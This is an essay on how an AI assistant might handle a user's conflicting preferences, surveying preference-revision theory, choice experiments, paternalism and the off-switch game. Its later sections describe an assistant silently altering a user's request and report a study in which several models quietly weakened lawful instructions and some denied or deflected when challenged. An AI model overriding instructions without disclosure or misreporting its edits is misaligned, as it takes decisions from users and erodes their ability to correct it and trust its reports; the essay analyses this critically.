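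This method suits Dana's savings plan better than counting her choices, because it can represent all three explanations for them. If she is giving in to temptation, she should start the deposits. If she has a false belief about what saving requires, she should revise it. If she doesn't value the savings enough to give up the trips, she should drop the plan. The assistant can assign each explanation a probability and update it as she says or does more. But the starting probabilities are normative assumptions, and with only a few months of data they could determine the answer.

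After finding present bias in Dana's choices, the assistant must still decide whether to favor her earlier or later preferences. Economists often use the long-run criterion, which judges a choice by the preferences a person has when all the options are still far in the future. If Dana plans every January to save in March but books a trip every March, the bookings are the mistakes under this criterion.

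Bernheim has objected that the criterion assumes the distant view is better. People may see things more clearly from a distance, but they may also over-intellectualise and forget how much an experience matters while they are having it. Dana may think of visiting her friends as just another expense in January, but have a better idea of what a visit is worth in March, when one of them phones in tears.

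*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that whether to use the earlier or later preference as the standard depends on why the preference changed. If the person gave in to temptation, the earlier preference seems right. If their circumstances changed, perhaps through illness or parenthood, the later one does. This is plausible, but the assistant then can't tell from the timing which choice is the error, and needs information about what happened between January and March.

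### The rational agent inside the person

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the whole project of removing biases to find what a person really prefers, which economists and philosophers call preference purification. They argue that it pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent with true preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes, but that nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent or shown that it exists.

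In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another experiment, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. The long-run criterion can't identify which choice is the error, because everyone chose a week ahead. Hungry workers may overvalue the unhealthy snack, or well-fed workers may undervalue it.

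Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two energy companies sell the same product and a customer chooses the more expensive tariff because it is confusing, we can reasonably say that the customer preferred to pay less. That judgment relies on an objective ranking of the prices, and there is no similar ranking of apples and Mars bars, or of Dana's savings and her friends.

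The objection applies to Evans and colleagues' model if we treat the preferences it infers as Dana's true ones, since it describes her as someone with stable preferences whose planning gets in the way of satisfying them. The objection is weaker if we use the model only to predict what she will later say she wanted. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality. On this approach, purified preferences could be ones that fit together, whether or not they already exist in the person's mind. This avoids the doubtful psychology of an inner agent, but coherence alone would still allow more than one set of purified preferences for Dana.

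### Ranking the preferences themselves

Formal theories of preference revision make explicit how to choose which preferences to give up when they conflict. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) adapts the AGM theory of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them. In its simplest example, someone prefers item 1 to item 2 and item 2 to item 3, and then learns that they must prefer item 3 to item 1. They therefore have to give up at least one of the old preferences, and a priority ranking of those preferences determines which.

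Suppose Dana has told the assistant that she prefers the trip to the laptop and the laptop to the savings. She now adds that she would rather have the savings than the trip. There are three possible results:

- If her preference for the trip over the laptop has higher priority, her new ranking is savings, trip, laptop.
- If her preference for the laptop over the savings has higher priority, her new ranking is laptop, savings, trip.
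- If the two have equal priority, she gives up both and keeps only her preference for the savings over the trip.

With more options, the procedure first keeps every old preference that isn't part of the conflict. It then adds back the others in order of priority, skipping any that would create a cycle.

This method protects the preference that the swaps index classed as an error. It is a good choice if Dana has just thought carefully about her finances, and a bad one if her latest preference is a passing mood. Haret and Wallner say they aim only to make sure that people choose coherently, not to prescribe the right choice, so the priorities have to come from somewhere else. The assistant could use her record, in which she chose the trip over the laptop 8 times and the laptop over the savings 7 times. The resulting ranking would be savings, trip, laptop, which contradicts only two more choices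 than the best ranking.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* deals with conflicts between the layers of a person's preferences, from short-term wants up to abstract values. They let D stand for how much the layers disagree at a given time, and require that

the sum of γ^*t* × D(*t*) over the whole interaction ≤ ε

where γ is at most 1 and can reduce the weight of later conflict, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. This is a limit, not a penalty to be subtracted from the assistant's reward, so the assistant can't make up for too much conflict by pleasing Dana more in other ways.

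One way to measure D is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. If Dana's short-term wants rank the options trip, laptop, savings, and her goals rank them savings, laptop, trip, then D is 3. The assistant could reduce D to zero by changing either her wants or her goals, and the formula gives no reason to choose one over the other. Kanwal and Tran suggest which layer to change in one example, where someone works for an income to support their family but the work starts to harm family life. They say that restoring coherence may require revising the income goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again. By the same reasoning, if Dana's friendships are part of who she is, she should probably change the savings plan.

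Other constraints in the proposal limit how far and how fast an assistant may shift someone's preferences, and require that the person would endorse the outcome afterwards. Without them, an assistant could meet the coherence limit by talking Dana out of caring about her friends. But the limits could also clash, because the formula counts all the conflict between her layers, including any she had before she used the assistant. If she starts with a lot of conflict, the assistant might be unable to satisfy one limit without breaking another. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the limits or how to measure disagreement, so their proposal is not yet specific enough for an assistant to follow.

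The table shows which repair each method favours for Dana's cycle and her savings plan, assuming she has made no deposits and keeps booking trips.

| Method | Her cycle | Her savings plan |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps index | Drop the preference for savings over the trip | Drop the plan, since she keeps choosing to spend |
| Bradley-Terry | Rank the trip first and the other two level | Drop the plan, for the same reason |
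| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Drop nothing and rank nothing | Drop the plan, if she has never once chosen to save |
| Reward model with a cyclic part | Keep all three preferences | Drop the plan, unless other choices complicate the picture |
| Present-bias model with the long-run criterion | Drop the preference for the laptop over savings, if the laptop is the temptation | Start the deposits, or revise the belief if that is the likelier error |
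| Haret and Wallner's revision | Keep the newest preference and drop one or both of the others | Keep whichever preference she expressed last |
| *Constructive Alignment* | Not designed for a cycle within one layer | Revise the plan if it conflicts with a deeper commitment |

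## What people revise when shown their own inconsistency

None of these methods involves showing Dana the conflict and asking which side she would change. Economists have tried this in experiments, mostly with lotteries. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier tried it on himself. He noticed that one of his preferences broke an axiom he accepted (a general rule for making consistent choices), and he reversed the preference. In 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

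### Six rules and a chance to revise

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks an axiom and the person wouldn't stand by the choice after understanding what it and the axiom imply.

They first offered participants six axioms as rules that would determine their choices. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Anyone who turned the rule down would choose between A and C themselves. Participants saw the options only as coloured circles, so they had to judge each rule without knowing which lotteries it would apply to. Any decision in the experiment could be the one that determined their pay.

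On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted any given axiom. To check that they weren't accepting every rule they saw, the researchers included control rules with the opposite content, such as one that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, about 10 percent accepted a given control rule.

Participants then answered 33 lottery questions, many from earlier studies in which people had often broken the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had rejected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So an assistant can't conclude that Dana rejects a principle just because she keeps breaking it.

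Finally, the researchers showed participants each accepted rule beside the choices that broke it, and told them only that following the rule would have meant choosing differently. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or change nothing. Like a wide-scope requirement, this left open whether to revise the choices or the rule.

Participants violated axioms they had accepted 468 times. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of these cases, gave up the axiom in 13 percent, and left the conflict in place in 37 percent. In the remaining 3 percent, they changed both their choices and their acceptance of the axiom, or made changes that still didn't fit. The results varied a great deal between axioms.

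| Axiom | What it tells people to do | Changed the choice | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same two lotteries come up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
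| Branch independence | If two lotteries share an outcome, don't change your choice when another shared outcome replaces it | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, still do so when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

When participants resolved a conflict by changing either the axiom or their choices, but not both, they kept the axiom 79 percent of the time. They kept the control rules, which were designed to be unattractive, 36 percent of the time. The gap suggests that most people weren't simply obeying the rule on the screen. But 36 percent is high for unattractive rules, and some of those participants may have deferred to a rule just because they had accepted it earlier.

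The conflicts that people left in place are hard to interpret. Someone who violates stochastic dominance picks a lottery that is worse for anyone who wants more money. It was also the most popular axiom, accepted by 90 percent of participants, yet they left about half of the violations in place. They may not have understood the explanation, since this is one of three axioms that the experiment presented using mixtures of lotteries. They may also have been tired, since in a version where turning down a rule cost $1, people left 33 percent of conflicts in place at their first chance to revise and 65 percent at their last. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors have also argued that a person can sensibly keep a rule and make an exception to it.

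### When most violations look intentional

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that this design favoured the axioms. A sensible rule may look even better next to an absurd one, and nothing in the experiment gave participants a reason to reject an axiom. In their own version, run in Bonn, they used four of the axioms and no control rules, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule.

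The way the lotteries were displayed could also reveal a reason for breaking an axiom. In one question, option A offers a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9, while option B offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9, so A dominates B. However, one random number determined both results, and for 20 of the 100 possible numbers, A paid nothing and B paid €30. Someone who dreads missing out might choose B to avoid that regret, and might not consider this a mistake.

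At the revision stage, participants reviewed all their choices relating to an axiom together, including choices that already fitted it. People who had rejected the axiom did this too. Herweg and colleagues then classified a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the axiom and followed it, and as intentional if the person finally rejected the axiom and still broke it.

The main results cover 237 people and four axioms, which makes 948 cases. In 59 percent of cases the person never broke the axiom, and in 16 percent the pattern was unclear. The other 25 percent were clear violations, of which about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent mistakes.

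This contradicts Nielsen and Rehbeck less directly than it seems to. They studied only people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. The Bonn figures also include people who rejected an axiom, broke it and saw no reason to change anything. Their choices didn't conflict with a rule they had accepted, and they account for roughly 70 percent of the violations classed as intentional. When Herweg and colleagues excluded everyone who had initially rejected the axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

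| Axiom | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Even among people who had accepted the axiom, mistakes clearly outnumbered intentional violations only for dominance, so the changes in design probably mattered as well. The display seems to explain little of the difference, because when the researchers showed the lotteries to another 112 people as plain lists, as in the American study, most clear-cut violations of the other three axioms were again intentional. Nobody in this group broke dominance, compared with 52 percent in the main experiment. The lists made the better lottery obvious but also hid what might have caused regret, so we can't tell which of these stopped people from breaking dominance.

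Of the two studies, Nielsen and Rehbeck's is the better guide to what Dana might revise if she has accepted a principle and her choices break it. If the assistant has only assumed that she accepts the principle, the Bonn study gives it good reason to check. Only 40 percent of the Bonn participants initially wanted choices made for them according to branch independence, which economists commonly treat as a requirement of rational choice.

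### Which results hold up

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time, using statistical tests that allow for each person having made many choices. They confirmed that people prefer every axiom to its opposite. But people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its control rule for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four as mistakes.

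That conclusion seems too strong for consistency. Participants corrected 79 percent of their violations of it, and the comparison with the control rule failed largely because so few people had accepted that rule that there were only seven violations of it. The doubt about independence is better founded. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that axiom online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of violations and did so at the same rate for its opposite.

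Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of these, 78 percent accepted the axiom and 51 percent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 percent accepted both. Many of them were probably paying little attention. People who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7 percent for the control rule. In the original laboratory data, the corresponding figures were 71 and 17 percent. The effect is therefore real for this axiom, but its size depends heavily on the people and the setting.

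### Choices about retirement

Dana's savings have more in common with the choices in an experiment from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020). In it, 596 Cornell students chose between imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. The students saw the same investments in several formats, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall chances.

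The researchers showed students two of their own choices and asked, without stating an axiom, whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. About half of the pairs were placebos in which the choices already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session revised 46 percent of their inconsistent pairs and only 2 percent of the placebos, so the question alone didn't make them change their answers. Inconsistencies fell from 22 percent of the possible number at the start of the first session to 8 percent at the end of the second.

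Cycles fell even further, from 38 to 5 percent, but the way students were asked to revise makes this drop less impressive. Students who had chosen in a cycle could either rank the options or decline to, and the ranking allowed no ties, so everyone who gave one automatically became consistent. Of the refusals, 46 percent came from students who said they didn't know which option they preferred, and only 15 percent from students who found the options equally good. Some of these students may have been unable to compare the options, just as Dana may be unable to compare Lisbon with $600 in savings.

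One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students made different investment choices for age 50 depending on whether they were also deciding to pass up a safe investment at 35. They did this in about 14 percent of possible cases at both the beginning and the end. Under expected utility theory, the earlier option is irrelevant by then, but these students may have cared about what they had given up.

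### When explanations push people away from an axiom

Savage's sure-thing principle says that if two options give the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. People often break it in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options.

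In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against Savage's axiom and found that few changed their minds. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. According to an earlier version of a paper by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), these people broke the axiom systematically only after reading the arguments. If Dana broke an axiom more often after hearing the case for it, it would be odd to explain her choices by ignorance of the axiom.

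The explanation people hear can also matter a lot. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) let people bet on drawing one of three colours. White came from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, while green and yellow came from a second urn that held only those two colours in unknown proportions. Under expected utility theory, white is never the best bet, because a person must think at least one of the other colours has a chance of 50 percent or more.

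Without further explanation, 45 percent bet on white. Another group watched a video explaining that tossing an imaginary coin to choose between green and yellow gives a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the proportions, and 27 percent of them bet on white. A third group watched that video and a second one, which explained that once the coin has landed, nobody knows the chance of winning, and 58 percent of them bet on white. The rise from 45 to 58 percent could be chance, but the gap between 27 and 58 percent is too large to attribute easily to chance. Both videos were accurate. An assistant could similarly influence which choice Dana calls a mistake by choosing which true facts to mention.

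### Whether the revised choice deserves more authority

Nielsen and Rehbeck give the revised choice more authority because people make it with strictly more information. Benjamin and colleagues, like Railton, appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions. They think reconsidering brings people closer to those conditions, but acknowledge that getting closer may not improve their preferences.

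The study's best evidence comes from the second session, two to four weeks later. Students' initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68 percent of the time, and their final choices agreed 72 percent of the time. This small improvement suggests that some students were moving towards a stable view, because if they had just been tidying up their answers, they might have settled on a different consistent set each time.

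The students' reasons are harder to interpret. In 46 percent of the cases where they revised an inconsistent pair, they said they had made a mistake at first. In 38 percent, they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences. But the questions may have given them new preferences, in which case the first choice wasn't an error when they made it.

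Students may also have revised their choices because they felt pressure from the experimenters. The placebos and control rules help rule out a general urge to change answers or follow rules, but they are less useful for ruling out the more specific feeling that a sensible person should remove an inconsistency once shown it. Students explained only about 1 percent of their revisions by saying they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice such pressure or want to admit to it.

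More reflective people weren't especially likely to side with the independence axiom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants took a test of whether they stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36 percent of cases and gave up the axiom in 17 percent. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the view that people side with the axiom because they have thought harder.

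Other ways of detecting bad choices can give conflicting results. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people, including on people's reluctance to take small gambles. Checking for misunderstandings gave no reason to call this reluctance a mistake, while checking for low confidence cast doubt on the choices of people who weren't reluctant. The third method, which checks for the same pattern of choices in similar tasks that have a right answer, classed the reluctance as an error. Bernheim and colleagues also ask what evidence could prove that someone who understood their options and chose the best one by their own standards should have had a different objective.

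A revised choice seems to deserve more weight when the person can point to something they had missed, such as that two descriptions were of the same gamble, and still agrees with the revision weeks later. The case for preferring the revised choice is much weaker if nothing has changed except that someone pointed out an inconsistency.

### From lotteries to Dana's ends

Dana's preference cycle is the closest match to these experiments. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures for transitivity suggest that if she agrees her preferences among the trip, the laptop and the savings should form a ranking, she will probably want to change one of her choices. But transitivity doesn't determine which one.

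Dana's savings plan is an end, whereas the axioms in these experiments are rules about how choices fit together. A trip that breaks the plan is therefore not equivalent to a choice that breaks an axiom. The corresponding rule for Dana is means-end coherence, which she could fully accept and follow by dropping the plan. No participant in these studies had to decide whether to give up an end.

The stakes were also very different. In the Ohio laboratory, nobody could win more than $30 from a lottery, and switching lotteries didn't let down a friend. The Cornell students chose among larger sums, but the money was imaginary and retirement was more than forty years away for most of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a financial adviser could improve someone's saving by making them treat a month's delay the same way whenever it occurs. They leave the question open and couldn't answer it from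 their experiment.

Even with lotteries, it would be risky for an assistant to assume that the principle is right and the choice is wrong. If it had automatically changed every choice that broke an accepted axiom in the Ohio laboratory, it would have done what participants themselves did in 47 percent of violations. In 13 percent it would have enforced an axiom the person wanted to give up, and in 37 percent it would have altered choices the person left alone. Giving up the axiom every time would have matched only 13 percent of their decisions. So if Dana has accepted a principle, the assistant can reasonably guess that she is more likely to change the choice than the principle, but that guess doesn't entitle it to make the change for her.

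## Correcting, asking or complying

Even if an assistant has good grounds for thinking Dana's request is a mistake, it needs some authority to act on that judgment. Suppose she still has her savings plan, which takes all of the $1,000 a month she has for saving and travel, but she asks for the monthly $600 trips anyway. The assistant could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | What Dana can do about it |
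|---|---|---|
| Comply | Books the monthly trips and doesn't mention the plan | Nothing, unless she notices the conflict herself |
| Comply and point out the conflict | Books the trips, then tells her that they leave $400 a month for saving | Cancel, if the tickets allow it |
| Ask first | Tells her the same thing before booking, and waits for her answer | Change the plan, the trips or her budget, or go ahead anyway |
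| Silently correct | Books one trip every three months and reports that her travel is arranged | Nothing, unless she checks the bookings |

An assistant that silently corrects her has decided that the trips are the mistake, and it carries out the request it thinks she should have made.

### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the monthly trips are a mistake. Cutting them back gains Dana 10 points if they are a mistake and loses her 30 if they express a value. Asking her a question takes away 1 point for the time and attention she spends answering, and complying scores 0.

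| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Baseline | 0 |
| Silently correct | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Ask first | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7 |

Asking does better because Dana stops the correction when it would be wrong. If *p* is the probability of a mistake, silent correction beats asking only when

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 10*p* − 1

which simplifies to *p* > 29/30, or about 0.967. The benefit of 10 appears on both sides and cancels out, since asking secures it too. So even if Dana would gain a great deal from the correction, that is no argument for making it silently.

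The value of complying and then pointing out the conflict depends on whether Dana can cancel the tickets. If she can cancel for free and reading the note subtracts half a point, this response is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5, slightly more than asking. If she can't cancel, the note comes too late for these trips.

The assistant does better not to ask about trivial matters. If the benefit is 1, the harm is 3 and asking still subtracts 1, silent correction is worth 0.2 and asking is worth −0.2. When Dana types "Lisbn", the assistant should search for Lisbon. It can still show the corrected name in the confirmation, which takes almost none of her time.

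The 0.8 has to be the probability that the trips are the mistake, not the probability that Dana has made any mistake at all. Suppose the assistant is 80 percent sure that something is wrong, but thinks the plan and the trips are equally likely to be the problem. The probability that cutting the trips is right is then only 0.4, and silent correction is worth 4 − 18 = −14. Asking is still worth 7 if changing the plan would help her as much as cutting the trips, because she can say which one to change. Even 0.4 may be too high, because participants in the Ohio lottery experiment changed fewer than half of the choices that broke a rule they had accepted.

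The calculation also assumes that Dana answers correctly. If she answers wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, whether or not the trips are a mistake, asking is worth 7 − 14*e*. Asking still beats silent correction unless she is wrong more than about 36 percent of the time. That could happen if the assistant asks a leading question, such as whether she really wants to wreck her savings plan.

The last assumption is that 30 points can represent the harm of overriding something Dana values. This treats her authority over her own life as one more factor to weigh against the benefits, and many philosophers reject that view.

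### The off-switch game

The calculation is a version of a model from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. In it, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, which is worth the average of *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and let the person switch it off. If the person knows *U* and decides accordingly, this is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because the person allows the good outcomes and prevents the bad ones.

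The third option is never worse than the others, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. In Dana's case, the third option is worth 8 and acting at once is worth 2. The difference of 6 is the expected harm she would prevent. Subtracting 1 from the 8 for the question leaves 7.

The robot has less reason to wait if it is nearly certain what the person wants, or if the person often makes the wrong decision. An overconfident assistant will therefore stop asking too soon. Suppose it puts the probability of a mistake at 98 percent in cases where the person is mistaken only 80 percent of the time. By its estimate, silent correction is worth 9.2 and asking is worth 8.8, so it doesn't ask. Its users get an average of 2, when asking would have given them 7.

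*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes the best case for letting an assistant depart from orders. In its model, a person gives a series of orders and sometimes makes a mistake. A robot that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far can do better than one that follows each order literally, because it can recognise an order that doesn't fit the rest.

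This advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person. Milli and colleagues also found that robots whose models leave out something the person cares about can do worse than obedient ones. An assistant that has Dana's bank records but doesn't know about her friends is in this position. It sees every trip as a $600 lapse, and more bank records won't correct that. The paper suggests that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

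Neither model includes a robot that changes the order and hides the change. In the off-switch game, the person can stop the robot only because she knows what it proposes to do.

### When interference is paternalistic

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

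Mill's reasoning fits the Humean test, since the man on the bridge has a false belief about how to reach the other side. It also limits what anyone may do about that belief. An assistant can nearly always warn Dana, because a message takes seconds. The closest case to the bridge might be a payment to a fraudster scheduled for 3 a.m., while she is asleep. Holding the payment until she wakes up seems justified if the assistant then tells her what it did. A monthly trip to Lisbon is not that urgent, and whether it is worth the money is the kind of question Mill left to the person.

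The philosopher Joel Feinberg later distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with a dangerous choice if the choice isn't sufficiently voluntary, for instance because the person is misinformed, coerced or drugged. It also allows temporary interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism allows others to protect competent adults even from their voluntary choices. Feinberg defended the soft form and rejected the hard one.

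Asking Dana first is an example of the temporary kind. The assistant delays her booking long enough to learn whether she knows how the trips affect her plan. If she has the facts and repeats the request, a soft paternalist has no further grounds for stopping her.

If incoherent attitudes were enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit the assistant to correct it, and most of Feinberg's distinction would disappear. People constantly do things that don't fit their plans, and Feinberg didn't think a choice was involuntary just because it was foolish. The case for delay is stronger if Dana's judgment is impaired when she makes a request, for example if she asks for twelve non-refundable trips at two in the morning after an evening of drinking.

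Seana Shiffrin gave a different account of what is wrong with paternalism in a 2000 article on contract law. In her view, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for another person's, on matters that are legitimately that person's to control, because they think their own judgment is better. Her definition is broader than the usual one because paternalism needn't restrict anyone's liberty or be motivated by the person's good. She objects to it because it disrespects the person's capacity to judge.

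On this account, silently cutting Dana's trips wrongs her even if the trips were a mistake and she ends up better off. The illustrative calculation leaves this out, because it counts a right correction as pure gain. If we also subtracted 3 points every time for the disrespect, the value of silent correction would fall from 2 to −1, below that of complying. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin might refuse to put a number on the disrespect and rule the option out. Pointing out the conflict is much easier to defend, because it gives Dana a consideration to judge for herself.

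### Helping people keep to their own plans

There is also a serious case for doing more than Dana asks at a given moment. She made the savings plan too, and an assistant that books every trip she requests helps her undermine it. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are so prone to errors about how to reach their goals that governments may sometimes force them to use better means, which she thinks helps them get what they themselves want. Cass Sunstein similarly distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends, and compares the first to a satnav that gives directions to a destination the driver has chosen.

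The comparison works for the forgotten bonus, where Dana's goal is clear and she is mistaken about the facts. It works less well when she wants both financial security and time with her friends, because the assistant would have to choose which goal to pursue.

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan to help employees save more without overriding their choices. Under the plan, called Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, and could leave at any time. Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 that 78 percent of the employees offered the plan at the first company joined. Of those who joined, 80 percent stayed through the fourth pay rise, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. These employees had chosen to join, so the increase in saving can't be attributed entirely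 to the plan.

Dana's assistant could offer something similar. In January, it might ask whether she wants it to delay travel bookings by a day in any month when she has missed her deposit. If she says yes, delaying a booking in March carries out her instruction. She should be able to cancel the arrangement, though perhaps not the moment she sees a cheap fare. She decides how hard it should be to cancel, ideally when she sets the rule.

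### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat users' goals, and both favour open disagreement over silent correction. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model should politely push back when a request runs against the user's interests, judged from context and the user's expressed long-term goals, and should then respect the user's decision. It should also make clear when it isn't fully following an instruction, before acting if possible, so that the user can fix any problem.

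Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should look beyond the literal request to the user's deeper goals and unstated standards, without assuming too much about them. It should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it that way. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker result as its best work. It should not do something else instead unless the user asks.

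The documents differ in how much they let a model consider beyond what Dana has told it. OpenAI's refers to goals the user has expressed, and Dana did express a savings goal. Anthropic's also asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term wellbeing while avoiding paternalism. That could help a user who has never mentioned a goal but is plainly harming herself, though it also gives a model more room to decide what is good for her. In Dana's case, both lead to roughly the same response: mention the plan, then book the trips if she still wants them.

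### How often models silently override instructions

Models don't reliably behave as these documents describe. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models the same 145 business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a human resources policy or updating an internal software interface. The instructions were lawful and clear. A model could write what the user requested, or keep any suggested changes separate from the main draft. Weakening or altering the instructions without flagging the change counted as a silent override.

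With one run for each model and task, the study made 2,175 runs in total.

| Model | Developer | Share of tasks with a silent override |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models together | Various | About 4.5% |

These percentages include unfinished runs. Counting only completed runs, the rates were 46.3 percent for Opus and 35.8 percent for Fable. In financial and wealth management, the area closest to Dana's savings, the two Claude models overrode instructions 65.4 percent of the time and the others 6.5 percent. In legal work, the figures were 70.8 and 19.9 percent.

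Waseem AlShikh is a co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which sells AI software and its own language models to businesses. Writer competes with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the kind of customer the study describes, so it has a commercial interest in results that make their models look unreliable. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone without that interest to repeat the study.

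The design also has limits. Running each task only once per model shows little about how much a model's behaviour varies between runs. Deciding whether a draft "weakens" an instruction takes judgment, particularly in legal writing, where a small qualification may be routine. Many of the tasks also affect people other than the user. A model that softens a harsh personnel policy may be protecting employees rather than being paternalistic towards the manager who requested it. The manager can still reasonably complain, because the model could have stated its objection.

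AlShikh also challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns of conversation. In 75.4 percent of these cases the model admitted substituting its own judgment, and in 20 percent it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about why the model made the change, since language models often agree with users who accuse them. A user also has to notice the change before challenging it, and Dana might not compare her bookings with her request until a friend asks why she isn't coming in April.

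### Whether agents ask when they should

An assistant that doesn't override users may still fail to ask them anything. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, includes tasks designed to need information that only the user has. In 29.5 percent of attempts at these tasks, the agent finished without getting any reply from the user. Some of those attempts succeeded anyway, so Dana can't tell from a correct booking whether the assistant understood her or made a lucky guess.

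It is also hard to measure whether an agent asks for good reasons. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave ten models 48 matched pairs of scenarios in which an agent must either act or ask first. A crude keyword rule agreed with the benchmark's answers more often than eight of the ten models, yet it responded to the difference between the two scenarios in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A rule like "ask whenever a request costs over $500" would look similarly careful in Dana's case, but it would miss a $450 trip that broke her savings plan and would interrupt her every month even after she had dropped the plan.

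### Undermining judgment without overriding it

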